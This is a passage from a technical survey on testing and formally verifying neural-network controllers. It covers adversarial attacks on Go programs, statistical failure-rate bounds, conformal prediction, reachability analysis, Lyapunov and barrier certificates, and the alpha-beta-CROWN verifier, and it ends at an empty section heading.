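| Hand-written examples, December 2023 version | a new, non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written examples, May 2024 version | a cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | the adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | one trained separately | 512 | 81% |
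| Nine rounds of training | one trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | the original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence worked against the attacks it had already faced. The program with hand-written examples never lost to the original adversary, and after nine rounds the victim beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. A tester who used only those adversaries would have concluded that the defences were successful. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computation used for the program it beat. The 4% in the table is also real progress, since more search made that program much harder to attack, and the adversary's training stalled.

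A victim can also seem robust because the search for attacks on it was poor, as happened during the nine rounds. The victims from rounds five, six and eight held up well against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the final adversary later beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had become stuck in local minima.

A similar pattern appears in the strategy game StarCraft II. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the robustness gained from defensive training collapses when the attackers retrain and their number changes.

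It is debatable how much of this carries over to controllers. Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable case for defence, because the programs are superhuman on average, the rules limit the attacker to legal moves, and the game is adversarial by nature. If defence is hard there, they expect it to be harder in open-ended settings. But a Go adversary can use the whole board and hundreds of moves to build a trap, and can query its victim's network while it plays, whereas wind and friction do neither. Physical systems can also absorb small disturbances, and the designer can narrow the set of disturbances until a controller can handle all of them. For a simple linear plant, the designer can even calculate the worst case. We can therefore predict little about a cruise controller from the win rates in Go. The lesson about testing does transfer, because the hardened Go programs passed the same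 kind of check that many papers on control still report.

### What 1,000 clean runs establish

Random testing can put an upper bound on how often a controller fails. If the controller fails with probability p in each independent run, it passes N runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%, roughly 3/N. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million such runs. Showing at the same confidence that the controller meets the aviation threshold of one failure per billion flight hours would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

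A few failures don't ruin the calculation. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use the general rule. With k failures in N runs, the failure rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. One failure in 1,000 raises the 95% bound from 0.30% to about 0.47%. Extra confidence is cheap. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which takes only about 12 times as many clean runs as 95% confidence does.

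The choice of formula matters more. Corso and colleagues give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose result about averages. With 1,000 clean runs, this bound is 4.3% instead of 0.3%, and getting it down to one in a million would take nearly 2 trillion runs.

All these figures hold only for the distribution that the test runs came from. For example, ANYmal's simple controller passed 1,000 trials with random pushes, which puts its failure rate under such pushes below about 0.3%, but it fell every time against the learned adversary.

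Random tests can also miss a rare failure even without an adversary. If the disturbances that cause a crash have a combined probability of one in a million, 1,000 random samples have a 99.9% chance of missing them all. A search guided by the score may lead directly to them if the score falls as the disturbances get closer to causing a crash.

The bound also assumes that the tester fixed the controller before drawing the test runs. A controller that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 runs. If a team tests 20 such controllers, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the usual bound doesn't apply to a controller selected because it passed. Retraining after every failure and rerunning the same 1,000 cases is worse, because those cases have become training data.

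### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the cost of measuring a small failure rate. The tester makes dangerous conditions more frequent in the test than in reality, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

weight = probability in reality ÷ probability in the test

Suppose a certain combination of ice and hard braking occurs in one run in a million, and the tester raises that rate to one in ten. Each such run has a weight of 0.00001. In 1,000 test runs the combination comes up about 100 times, and if it always causes a crash, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of runs to see the combination even a few times.

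A single crash among the other 900 runs, where each weight is about 1.1, would raise the estimate more than a thousandfold. If the tester had sampled only icy conditions, that crash could never have appeared and the estimate would have stayed too low. Corso and colleagues state that the test distribution must give some probability to every disturbance that can cause a failure. The ideal distribution would contain only failures, in their true proportions, but constructing it requires the failure rate that the tester is trying to measure.

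In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model that predicts where failures occur, use it to choose the next simulations, and refit it with the results. This reduces the number of simulations needed, but the estimated failure probability can leave out a failure region that the model never predicts.

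Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by drawing a share α of the test runs from the suspected failure region and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). They also derive an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for a finite number of runs:

average weighted failure + √(2V̂ ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

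where V̂ is the variance of the weighted results. The tester must know both distributions well enough to compute the weights.

In their car-following example, a simplified model that assumed braking at 8 m/s² had labelled a set of starting states as safe. With braking at only 3 m/s², about 0.8% of those starts led to a collision, all close to the edge of the set. Ten times as many runs cut the error of their bound roughly tenfold, but cut the error of ordinary counting only about threefold. On a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, the gain was small. After a million runs, their bound was 1.38% and counting gave 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%.

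Their formula has a minimum that these examples do not reach, because its last term remains even when no run fails and the first two terms vanish. With 1,000 runs without a failure, α = 0.15 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1%, which is weaker than the 0.3% from simple counting. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million this way takes at least 10 million runs. The method measures failures more precisely when the tester can already produce them, but it does not make it easier to prove that they are extremely rare.

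### The scenario approach

Counting failures works when the controller's design is settled before testing. The scenario approach, from optimization theory, applies when the designer uses the random samples to choose part of the design. The designer draws N scenarios, picks the best design that satisfies all of them, and gets a bound on the probability that it will fail in a new scenario. The bound rises with the number of values the designer can adjust. With 1,000 scenarios and one adjustable value, the 95% bound is again 0.3%. With ten, it is about 1.6%, because a more flexible design can fit the samples without handling new cases.

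This standard result requires independent scenarios and a convex problem, roughly one in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Choosing a neural network's weights is not a convex problem, so a designer cannot train a whole controller on the samples and then apply the formula. Lin and Bansal avoid this difficulty by training first and then checking the result on fresh samples.

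Their main example has three cars that must avoid one another, described by nine state variables. A network had learned which starting states are safe. Of 3,684,118 random starts that it labelled safe, 731 led to a collision, so they could state with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the labelled region is safe. Lowering the required safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the region they could certify from 56% to 81% of the state space.

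The probability is over starting states, and the cars in the example face no outside disturbance. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. A region that is 99.979% safe may contain a small cluster of states that always fail, and an opponent who can choose the starting state would choose one of those.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a bound on the margin of the next run, not only on whether it passes. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, present it as a light statistical tool that works with any learned component. The tester runs the controller K times, records a score for each run where higher means worse, and sorts the scores. A new run then scores no worse than the one in position

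p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

with probability at least 1 − δ. To apply this to the gap between two cars, use the negative of each run's safety margin as the score. With K = 1,000 and δ = 1%, p is 991, which corresponds to the tenth-smallest margin. If that margin is 0.4 m, the next run keeps at least 0.4 m to spare with probability at least 99%.

The method requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, but it needs no model of the car and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Independent runs from the same distribution are exchangeable. The tester should count a whole run as a single sample, because neighbouring moments within one run are not exchangeable.

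With 1,000 runs, the chance that a new run does worse than all of them is at most 1 in 1,001. This is about a third of the earlier bound of 0.3% because it is an average over all the sets of 1,000 runs the tester might have drawn, while the earlier bound allows for an unlucky set. Lin and Bansal prove that the usual form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem, and for a fixed controller the two methods give the same bound at the same confidence. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies the result to a complete policy, using starting states drawn from the distribution expected in deployment.

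### When the conditions change after the test

A controller influences the states it later visits, so changing the controller changes the distribution of its runs. If a designer measures errors under one controller and uses them to make it more cautious, the new version follows different trajectories, and the old measurements no longer have the required distribution. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) studies this problem.

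*Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) collects its calibration runs with the safety margin switched off, then runs the controller with the margin on. The paper acknowledges that the exchangeability assumption therefore holds only approximately in operation, and it uses further simulation to check how often the bound holds.

Some methods allow for a limited change in the distribution. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) widens the bound according to how far the new distribution may lie from the old one. The simplest version measures that distance as the share of probability that moves. If at most 1% moves, a failure rate of 0.3% can rise to at most 1.3%. Justifying the 1% requires evidence beyond the calibration runs, which come only from the old distribution. An attacker who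 knows one failing disturbance can use it on every run, which moves almost all the probability and raises the failure rate to 100%.

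## How formal verification proves a closed loop safe

A proof, unlike a statistical bound, covers every disturbance in the disturbance set, however rare. A verifier calculates with whole sets of states instead of simulating one state at a time, and it rounds every set outwards. If these enlarged sets are still safe, so is every trajectory inside them, including the one a perfect adversary would choose.

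A small example can illustrate all the main methods. The plant is a single number x that grows by a fifth at each step unless the controller corrects it:

next x = 1.2x + u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1

The controller is a network with two neurons:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The aim is to prove that if x starts between −1 and 1, it never leaves that range. This is easy by hand because the two neurons together always give u = −x, so the next x is 0.2x + w. Nobody can simplify the formula this way for a network with hundreds of neurons, so a program has to prove the result from bounds on each neuron.

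### Enclosing every reachable state

The most direct method is reachability analysis. It starts from the set R₀ of initial states and computes, for each step, a set that contains every possible next state:

Rₜ₊₁ ⊇ { f(x, π(x), w) : x in Rₜ, w in W }

Verification starts from a set R₀ containing every allowed initial state and computes sets R₁ to R_T that satisfy Rₜ₊₁ ⊇ {f(x, π(x), w) : x ∈ Rₜ, w ∈ W}, where f is the plant, π is the controller and W is the disturbance set. If none of the sets from R₀ to R_T contains an unsafe state, no trajectory reaches one within T steps. Each computed set may be larger than the true one, which is usually too complicated to compute, so the check can raise a false alarm but can't miss a failure within those T steps.

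In the example, the exact sets are [−1, 1], then [−0.3, 0.3], then [−0.16, 0.16], and they close in on [−0.125, 0.125].

Reachability analysis normally gives a guarantee only up to the last step computed. The guarantee can extend to all later steps if every state in a set leads to another state in that set. Such a set is called invariant. Here, [−1, 1] is invariant because every state in it leads to a state in [−0.3, 0.3], which lies inside [−1, 1]. One step of calculation therefore shows that a system starting in [−1, 1] stays there forever, whatever the sequence of disturbances.

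### Lyapunov functions

It's often easier to find an invariant set by way of a function. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number, rather like an energy, that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. For a loop that runs in discrete steps without disturbances, the remaining condition is

V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1

After n steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, it falls below 1% of that value within 44 steps and keeps falling toward zero, so the loop converges to the target. Checking the condition for a single step from each state is therefore enough to prove convergence for all time.

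The condition has to hold only in a region that trajectories can't leave. The natural choice is the set of states where V is below some level ρ, which may be an ellipse or a stranger shape. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain, their verifier accepts only boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Demanding that V fall everywhere in a surrounding box tends to fail even when V is a valid certificate. They therefore check, for every x in the box, that

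V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and next x is in the box]

If a state has V below ρ, the first alternative is false, so the second must hold. The next state is then in the box and also has V below ρ, so the region is invariant and every trajectory that starts there converges.

For a plant described in continuous time, the condition limits the rate of change of V:

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x)

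Both sides of the inequality approach zero near the target, where a neural V can rarely satisfy it exactly. Li and colleagues exclude a small region around the target and prove that trajectories enter it in finite time and then stay there. The proof also has to show that the motion points inwards wherever the region meets the edge of the box.

A persistent disturbance can stop the state from ever settling. In the scalar example, a steady w of 0.1 holds x at 0.125. Li and colleagues give a version for this case, which allows V to rise by a limited amount at each step:

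V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) is never more than v

If V starts at or below ρ, its next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v. That is at most ρ when v/κ ≤ ρ, so V stays at or below ρ at every later step, provided each next state also stays in the box. For the scalar loop, taking V = |x| and ψ = |w| gives κ = 0.8 and v = 0.1. The smallest ρ that works is therefore 0.125, which is also the limit of the reachable sets.

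### Barrier functions

A follower car doesn't have to converge to anything. It only has to avoid the car in front. A barrier function h expresses this weaker demand. It is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside, and in continuous time it must satisfy

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −λh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some λ > 0

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the loop runs. Well inside the safe set, h can fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as h approaches zero, and at zero h cannot fall at all, so a trajectory that starts in the safe set never leaves it. If there are disturbances, the inequality must hold for every one of them. For discrete steps, the condition is h(next x) ≥ (1 − λ)h(x), with λ between 0 and 1. In the scalar example, h = 1 − |x| satisfies it with λ = 0.1.

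The hard part is finding h. For the two cars, the obvious candidate is the gap minus 2 m, but it fails. When the gap is exactly 2 m and the follower is the faster car, the gap shrinks at that moment however hard the follower brakes. A better candidate also reserves room for stopping. If both cars can brake at 5 m/s² and the follower reacts at once, then while the follower is faster one can use

h = gap − 2 − (follower's speed² − leader's speed²)/10

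With the follower at 20 m/s and the leader at 15 m/s, the last term is 17.5 m, so the state counts as safe only if the gap is at least 19.5 m. If both cars brake fully, h stays constant. The proof for a particular network must still show that the network brakes hard enough whenever h is near zero. A *control* barrier function meets a weaker condition, that some permitted action keeps h from falling too fast. It does not show that the network chooses that action.

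The same reasoning works outside vehicles. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, verify a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Programs that follow reachable sets through a closed loop accumulate error at each step, they note, which puts a guarantee for an unlimited course of treatment out of reach. They look instead for a property of a single dose that is enough on its own:

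present concentration + peak concentration added by the new dose ≤ safe limit

If the limit is 20 units and the blood already contains 14, the new dose may add at most 6 at its peak. The amount left from earlier doses can only fall, because doses are spaced at least as far apart as the time each takes to peak. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same check applies.

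Sirman and colleagues split the work between two programs. Marabou, a network verifier, handles the one-dose property, which is linear in the network's output. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, handles the pharmacology and the induction over doses. The division is sensible because neither program could easily do the whole job. But the theorem excludes only overdoses, so a network that never gave the drug would also satisfy it.

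### Bounding what a network can do

Checking each of these conditions means checking that some function F is positive for every x in a box. F may include the controller, the plant and a neural V. Li and colleagues' verifier, α,β-CROWN, treats F as a sequence of simple operations and computes a lower bound on it.

The simplest way to get such limits is interval arithmetic, which passes a range through each operation in turn. For the scalar loop with x in [−1, 1]:

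- 1.2x lies in [−1.2, 1.2].
- ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−1, 1].
- Adding these ranges to that of w puts the next x in [−2.3, 2.3].

This bound is correct but too loose to show that x stays in [−1, 1]. Reaching 2.3 would require x to be 1 in the plant and −1 in the controller at the same moment. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent, an error known as the dependency problem.

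The way a formula is written can determine whether a proof succeeds. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, give an example in which a proof requires a quantity never to be positive. The formula for that quantity has a computed range of [−5.75, 1.5] when multiplied out, which is inconclusive. Factoring it so that the repeated variables combine earlier gives a range of [−5, 0], which completes the proof.

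α,β-CROWN avoids much of this error by carrying straight-line formulas in x through the calculation. Only the bends in the ReLUs need approximating. When a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between −p and q, the ReLU lies between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ q(z + p)/(p + q), for any α between 0 and 1

In the example p and q are both 1, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. An upper limit on the next x takes the lower line for ReLU(x), which enters with a minus sign, and the upper line for ReLU(−x):

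next x ≤ 1.2x − αx + (0.5 − 0.5x) + 0.1 = (0.7 − α)x + 0.6

With α = 0 the right side reaches 1.3 at x = 1, which is still inconclusive. With α = 0.7 the x terms cancel and the upper limit is 0.6. By symmetry the lower limit is −0.6, so the next x lies within [−1, 1], which completes the proof. The verifier adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the result, and the α in its name refers to them.

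For a deep network, the program works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. To get a lower limit on F, it substitutes the lower line for each ReLU that has a positive coefficient and the upper line for each that has a negative one. When it reaches the inputs, it has a single linear formula whose minimum over a box is easy to compute. The pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, so the program first has to bound those ranges, which it can do with the same method.

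### Splitting, and three possible answers

If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier cuts the box in two and bounds each half, a method called branch-and-bound. In the scalar example, a cut at 0 fixes whether each neuron is active. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so the next x is 0.2x + w and lies in [−0.1, 0.3]. For x in [−1, 0], the next x lies in [−0.3, 0.1]. Both ranges are inside [−1, 1].

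| Method | Pieces | Range for next x | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | −2.3 to 2.3 | no |
| Intervals | 2 | −1.3 to 1.3 | no |
| Intervals | 4 | −0.8 to 0.8 | yes |
| Lines, α = 0 | 1 | −1.3 to 1.3 | no |
| Lines, α = 0.7 | 1 | −0.6 to 0.6 | yes |
| Lines | 2 | −0.3 to 0.3 | yes |

Only the last row gives the true range, but a proof can use any bound tight enough to fit inside the safe set. Crude bounds can also fit, but they require more pieces.

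The verifier discards each piece it has proved and keeps cutting the others. It can cut the longest side of a piece, or the side for which slope times length is largest, since that variable probably contributes most to the looseness of the bounds. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier can also split on a neuron, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases, and the β in its name refers to how it builds those cases into the bounds.

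A typical run begins with an attack, in which the program uses gradients to search from many starting points for an x that violates the condition. If it finds one, the answer is "falsified". Otherwise it computes bounds for the whole box, and if these prove the condition, the answer is "verified". If they don't, the program uses branch-and-bound to split the box into smaller pieces, and also searches inside them for violations. If time runs out with some pieces unresolved, the answer is "unknown".

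When a verifier reports a certificate's condition as "falsified", the certificate may be wrong rather than the controller. For example, in a loop with two state variables where the next x is 2y and the next y is 0, every trajectory reaches zero within two steps. But with V = x² + y², the state (0, 1) leads to (2, 0) and V rises from 1 to 4, so a verifier would correctly report a counterexample. With V = x² + 5y², the same loop passes.

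An "unknown" result means that the bounds were too loose to decide the question in the time available, so it is not evidence of either safety or danger.

### Why proofs become expensive

Suppose a bound's error is proportional to the width of the piece, and a box one unit wide gives an error of 1. If the true minimum of F is 0.01, the condition holds, but the verifier may need pieces a hundred times narrower to prove it. That means 100 pieces with one state variable and 100⁶, or a trillion, with six if all of them matter equally. Verifying a controller that satisfies its condition by a wide margin therefore takes far less computation than verifying one that barely does, and tighter bounds save more work as the number of dimensions rises.

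Better mathematics can remove some of this computation. Part of Harapanahalli and colleagues' check involves an n-by-n matrix whose entries are known only as ranges. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, trying every combination of the entries' minimum and maximum values would take 2¹⁰⁰ cases, more than 10³⁰. They apply a theorem that reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and verify a region in all ten dimensions. The number of cases still doubles with each added state variable.

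A second difficulty is that larger networks can have far more cases to check. Every neuron whose input range includes zero may be on or off, and 50 such neurons have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Bounds usually rule out most of them, but no known method is fast for every network. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) cites the result that neural network verification is NP-complete. It is this hard because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With true as 1 and false as 0, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The sum of such neurons, one per clause, is 0 only when every clause holds, and further neurons exclude values between 0 and 1. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT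 problem in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does.

The number of neurons is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. *ReluSplitter*, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, by making more of its neurons able to switch. The scalar controller also becomes harder to verify when it is written with two ReLUs instead of as u = −x. Without splitting, the tightest range that straight-line bounds can then give for the next x is −0.6 to 0.6, whereas for u = −x they give the exact range, −0.3 to 0.3.

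The third difficulty is that the overestimate grows with the horizon, because each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced. With plain intervals and no splitting, each step in the scalar example turns a range of ±r into ±(2.2r + 0.1). A range of ±1 grows to ±2.3, then ±5.16, and reaches nearly ±2,900 after ten steps, while the true range shrinks to about ±0.125. Lyapunov and barrier conditions avoid this growth because they involve only one step, but someone has to find a suitable function first.

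### What current verifiers can handle

Two annual competitions give a fair picture of current verification tools. VNN-COMP tests tools on questions about networks, mostly about a single pass from input to output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first in both tracks. In the main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters.

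Some of the questions come from control. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified them, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. Other questions concern whether neural safety certificates hold over an entire bounded state space, with the plant and the controller built into the network. These systems have two to six state variables and between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. Three programs settled all 12 of these questions, proving six and refuting six.

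Some questions remain open even for networks that aren't among the biggest. Ladner and colleagues include 60 questions about image classifiers trained specifically to be provable. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them (63%), but this is not a typical success rate, because the organisers had deliberately chosen many questions that it had earlier failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

The neural-controller category of ARCH-COMP is closer to closed-loop safety, since the plant and the network have to run together for seconds of simulated time. Its systems are much smaller. Sasaki and colleagues report that no controller in the 2026 edition had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The four participating programs were CORA, JuliaReach, immrax and CROWN-Reach, which combines the bounds from α,β-CROWN with polynomial enclosures of the plant's motion. The table shows some of the 12 tasks.

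| Closed loop | State variables | Hidden layers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 5 × 20 neurons | all four verified it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Unicycle robot | 4 | 1 × 500 | three verified it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | CORA verified it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | CORA and JuliaReach unknown |

Simulations suggested that the quadrotor's controller was correct, but proving it depended heavily on the quality of the bounds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could not prove the full task, but did prove it for starting positions and speeds within 0.004 of zero instead of 0.4. That is a hundredth of the range in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume.

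Spacecraft docking is hard to verify even though it has only four state variables and a linear plant. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, which limits speed as a nonlinear function of distance to the other craft. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states it computed "explodes over time". JuliaReach succeeded only with the range of initial speeds halved. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, the controller acts every 0.02 s for ten seconds, so the network runs 500 times. CORA verified that task only with each initial range cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of initial states.

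Showing that a controller is unsafe is often much quicker than proving it safe. Three of the programs took 2 to 7 seconds to show that an aircraft model with 12 state variables broke its rule. CORA and JuliaReach also enclose the trajectory that breaks the rule in guaranteed bounds, because an ordinary simulation has small errors.

Progress has been slower than in the other competition. The verified, falsified and unknown results were essentially the same as in 2025, though JuliaReach had become several times faster on some tasks. In favourable cases, closed-loop proofs are practical today for small controllers and systems with about a dozen state variables. A walking robot like the one in the *MAGICS* experiments, which has 36 state variables, is well beyond anything in these results.

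A controller's training can affect how hard it is to verify as much as its size does. One ARCH-COMP task has two networks of identical shape that steer a robot around an obstacle. One learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from single states, and the other learned from whole sets of uncertain states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the first network, but 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach verified only the second.

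## Training on counterexamples and then proving the result

Training affects how hard a controller is to verify, so designers can train one so that a later proof is likely to succeed. They usually train it together with a certificate, such as a Lyapunov or barrier function. The adversary now searches for states and disturbances at which the certificate's condition fails, and those points become training data. After training, a sound verifier checks the condition everywhere.

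This search is much smaller than the one in ordinary adversarial training because a certificate's condition concerns a single step. In the two-car example, it covers two speeds, a gap and one braking value, instead of the 200 braking values that ordinary adversarial training searches over. A weak adversary can make an unsafe controller look safe in ordinary adversarial training, but when a sound verifier makes the final check, the adversary can only waste time.

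### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Researchers call the method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. A typical version runs as follows:

1. Train the controller and the certificate on sampled states, with a penalty wherever the condition fails.
2. Search for points where it still fails.
3. Add those points to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds nothing, run the verifier. If it returns a counterexample, go back to step 3.

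For a Lyapunov function V in continuous time, the penalty at a state can be ReLU(∇V · f). The penalty is zero where V falls and equals V's rate of increase where V rises.

The search and the verifier can both supply counterexamples. The method in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) starts from random samples, adds points from gradient-based and other searches, and then adds any counterexamples found by an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions has a solution. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that pairing an imprecise learner with an exact verifier works on many kinds of certificate, though it acknowledges that the pairing seems unintuitive. It also describes FOSSIL, a software tool that automates the loop between learner and verifier.

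The one-number plant from the previous section shows how the loop works. The next x is 1.2x + u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1, and x must stay between −1 and 1. Let the controller be

u = −a ReLU(x) + b ReLU(−x)

and start with a = b = 0.2. The search finds a violation at x = 1 and w = 0.1, where the next x is 1.1. Training on that point raises a to 0.3, which brings the next x down to exactly 1. It does nothing for negative states, where b sets the response, so the next search finds x = −1 and w = −0.1. Training then raises b to 0.3, and no violations remain.

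### Where counterexample training falls short

The small controller is now safe, but with no margin. For states between 1 − h and 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 + 0.3h on the next x. This exceeds 1 however small h is, so a verifier that relies on intervals never completes the proof. Straight-line bounds would complete it, but they are also loose in larger networks.

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) distinguishes failures of learning from failures of certification. A low training loss on sampled states doesn't show that the condition holds between them, and a cautious verifier can reject a valid certificate. The points a verifier returns after a rejection are therefore not always real counterexamples. Preciado counts a point as a real counterexample only when a computed lower bound proves that it violates the condition.

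Preciado also calculates how much the margin matters for a verifier that checks a grid of points. Suppose each of n state variables lies between −B and B, the condition holds everywhere with a margin of at least s, and its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. The proof then succeeds with

1 + B√n L / s

grid points along each axis. With B = 1, n = 4, L = 10 and s = 0.1, this is 201 points per axis, or about 1.6 billion in total. Doubling the margin cuts the total to about 104 million. Training for a larger margin should therefore help, but in Preciado's matched experiments on a polynomial system, a training rule that aimed for the margin the verifier needed did not certify more candidates.

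CEGIS also needs a good starting point. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report that without one, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. They therefore add an earlier stage that estimates the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop converges to its target. They train V to approach 1 at the edge of this region and draw training points from inside and outside the current estimate. The training box starts small and expands to include the states that converging trajectories pass through.

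The choice of points matters because the region can be a tiny part of the box. For a pole on a cart, the region filled less than 1% of the final training box, so almost every random sample would have fallen outside the region. The table gives success rates on this task under three increasingly strict checks.

| Training | Simulated runs converge | Search finds no violation | Verifier proves the condition |
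|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, random samples in the first | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages in full | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the first stage alone, the controllers already worked in simulation, but their certificates were not valid. Counterexample training helped only to turn controllers that already worked into provable ones.

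A certificate can also satisfy its condition without certifying anything useful. The verifier accepts a state if V is at least ρ there or if V falls at the next step. Training could therefore make V large almost everywhere and leave hardly any states in the certified region. To prevent this, designers add a term to the training loss that rewards a larger region.

### Training on the verifier's own bound

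Certified training uses whole boxes of states instead of individual points. For each box, the training program computes the verifier's bound on the worst violation and adjusts the networks to reduce that bound. This is possible because the bounds are computed with ordinary arithmetic, which can be differentiated with respect to the networks' weights, as Li and colleagues explain in their α,β-CROWN tutorial.

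In the one-number example with boxes of width 0.25, the interval limit on the next x is 1.3 − 0.75a for x between 0.75 and 1. At a = 0.3 this limit is 1.075, so training still has an excess of 0.075 to reduce, even though no actual state violates the rule. Training raises a to 0.4, where the limit is exactly 1, and does the same for b. The interval calculation over the eight boxes from −1 to 1 then proves that the rule holds.

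*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this to Lyapunov functions. Its training data is a set of boxes that cover the region of interest. After each pass through the data, the program halves every box whose bound still allows a violation. It tries a cut along each dimension and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The loss also includes the worst point that a gradient search finds in each box, so training still uses counterexamples. Training can end with a few boxes unproved, which α,β-CROWN then splits further.

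They compared the approach with an earlier CEGIS method on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. When the controller could measure the full state, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the certified region was 16 times larger. When the controller had to estimate the state from partial measurements, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours, and the region was 164 times larger. The α,β-CROWN tutorial reports a fivefold speed-up for a planar quadrotor, so the speed-up evidently depends on the comparison.

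The same idea helps when the plant is random. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains certificates that a system will reach its goal and avoid danger with a stated probability. Training on bounds worked for random processes with three to five dimensions, for which an earlier method found no valid certificate. It also produced controllers and certificates together for four systems, each with a required probability of 95%.

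### A pendulum under any permitted push

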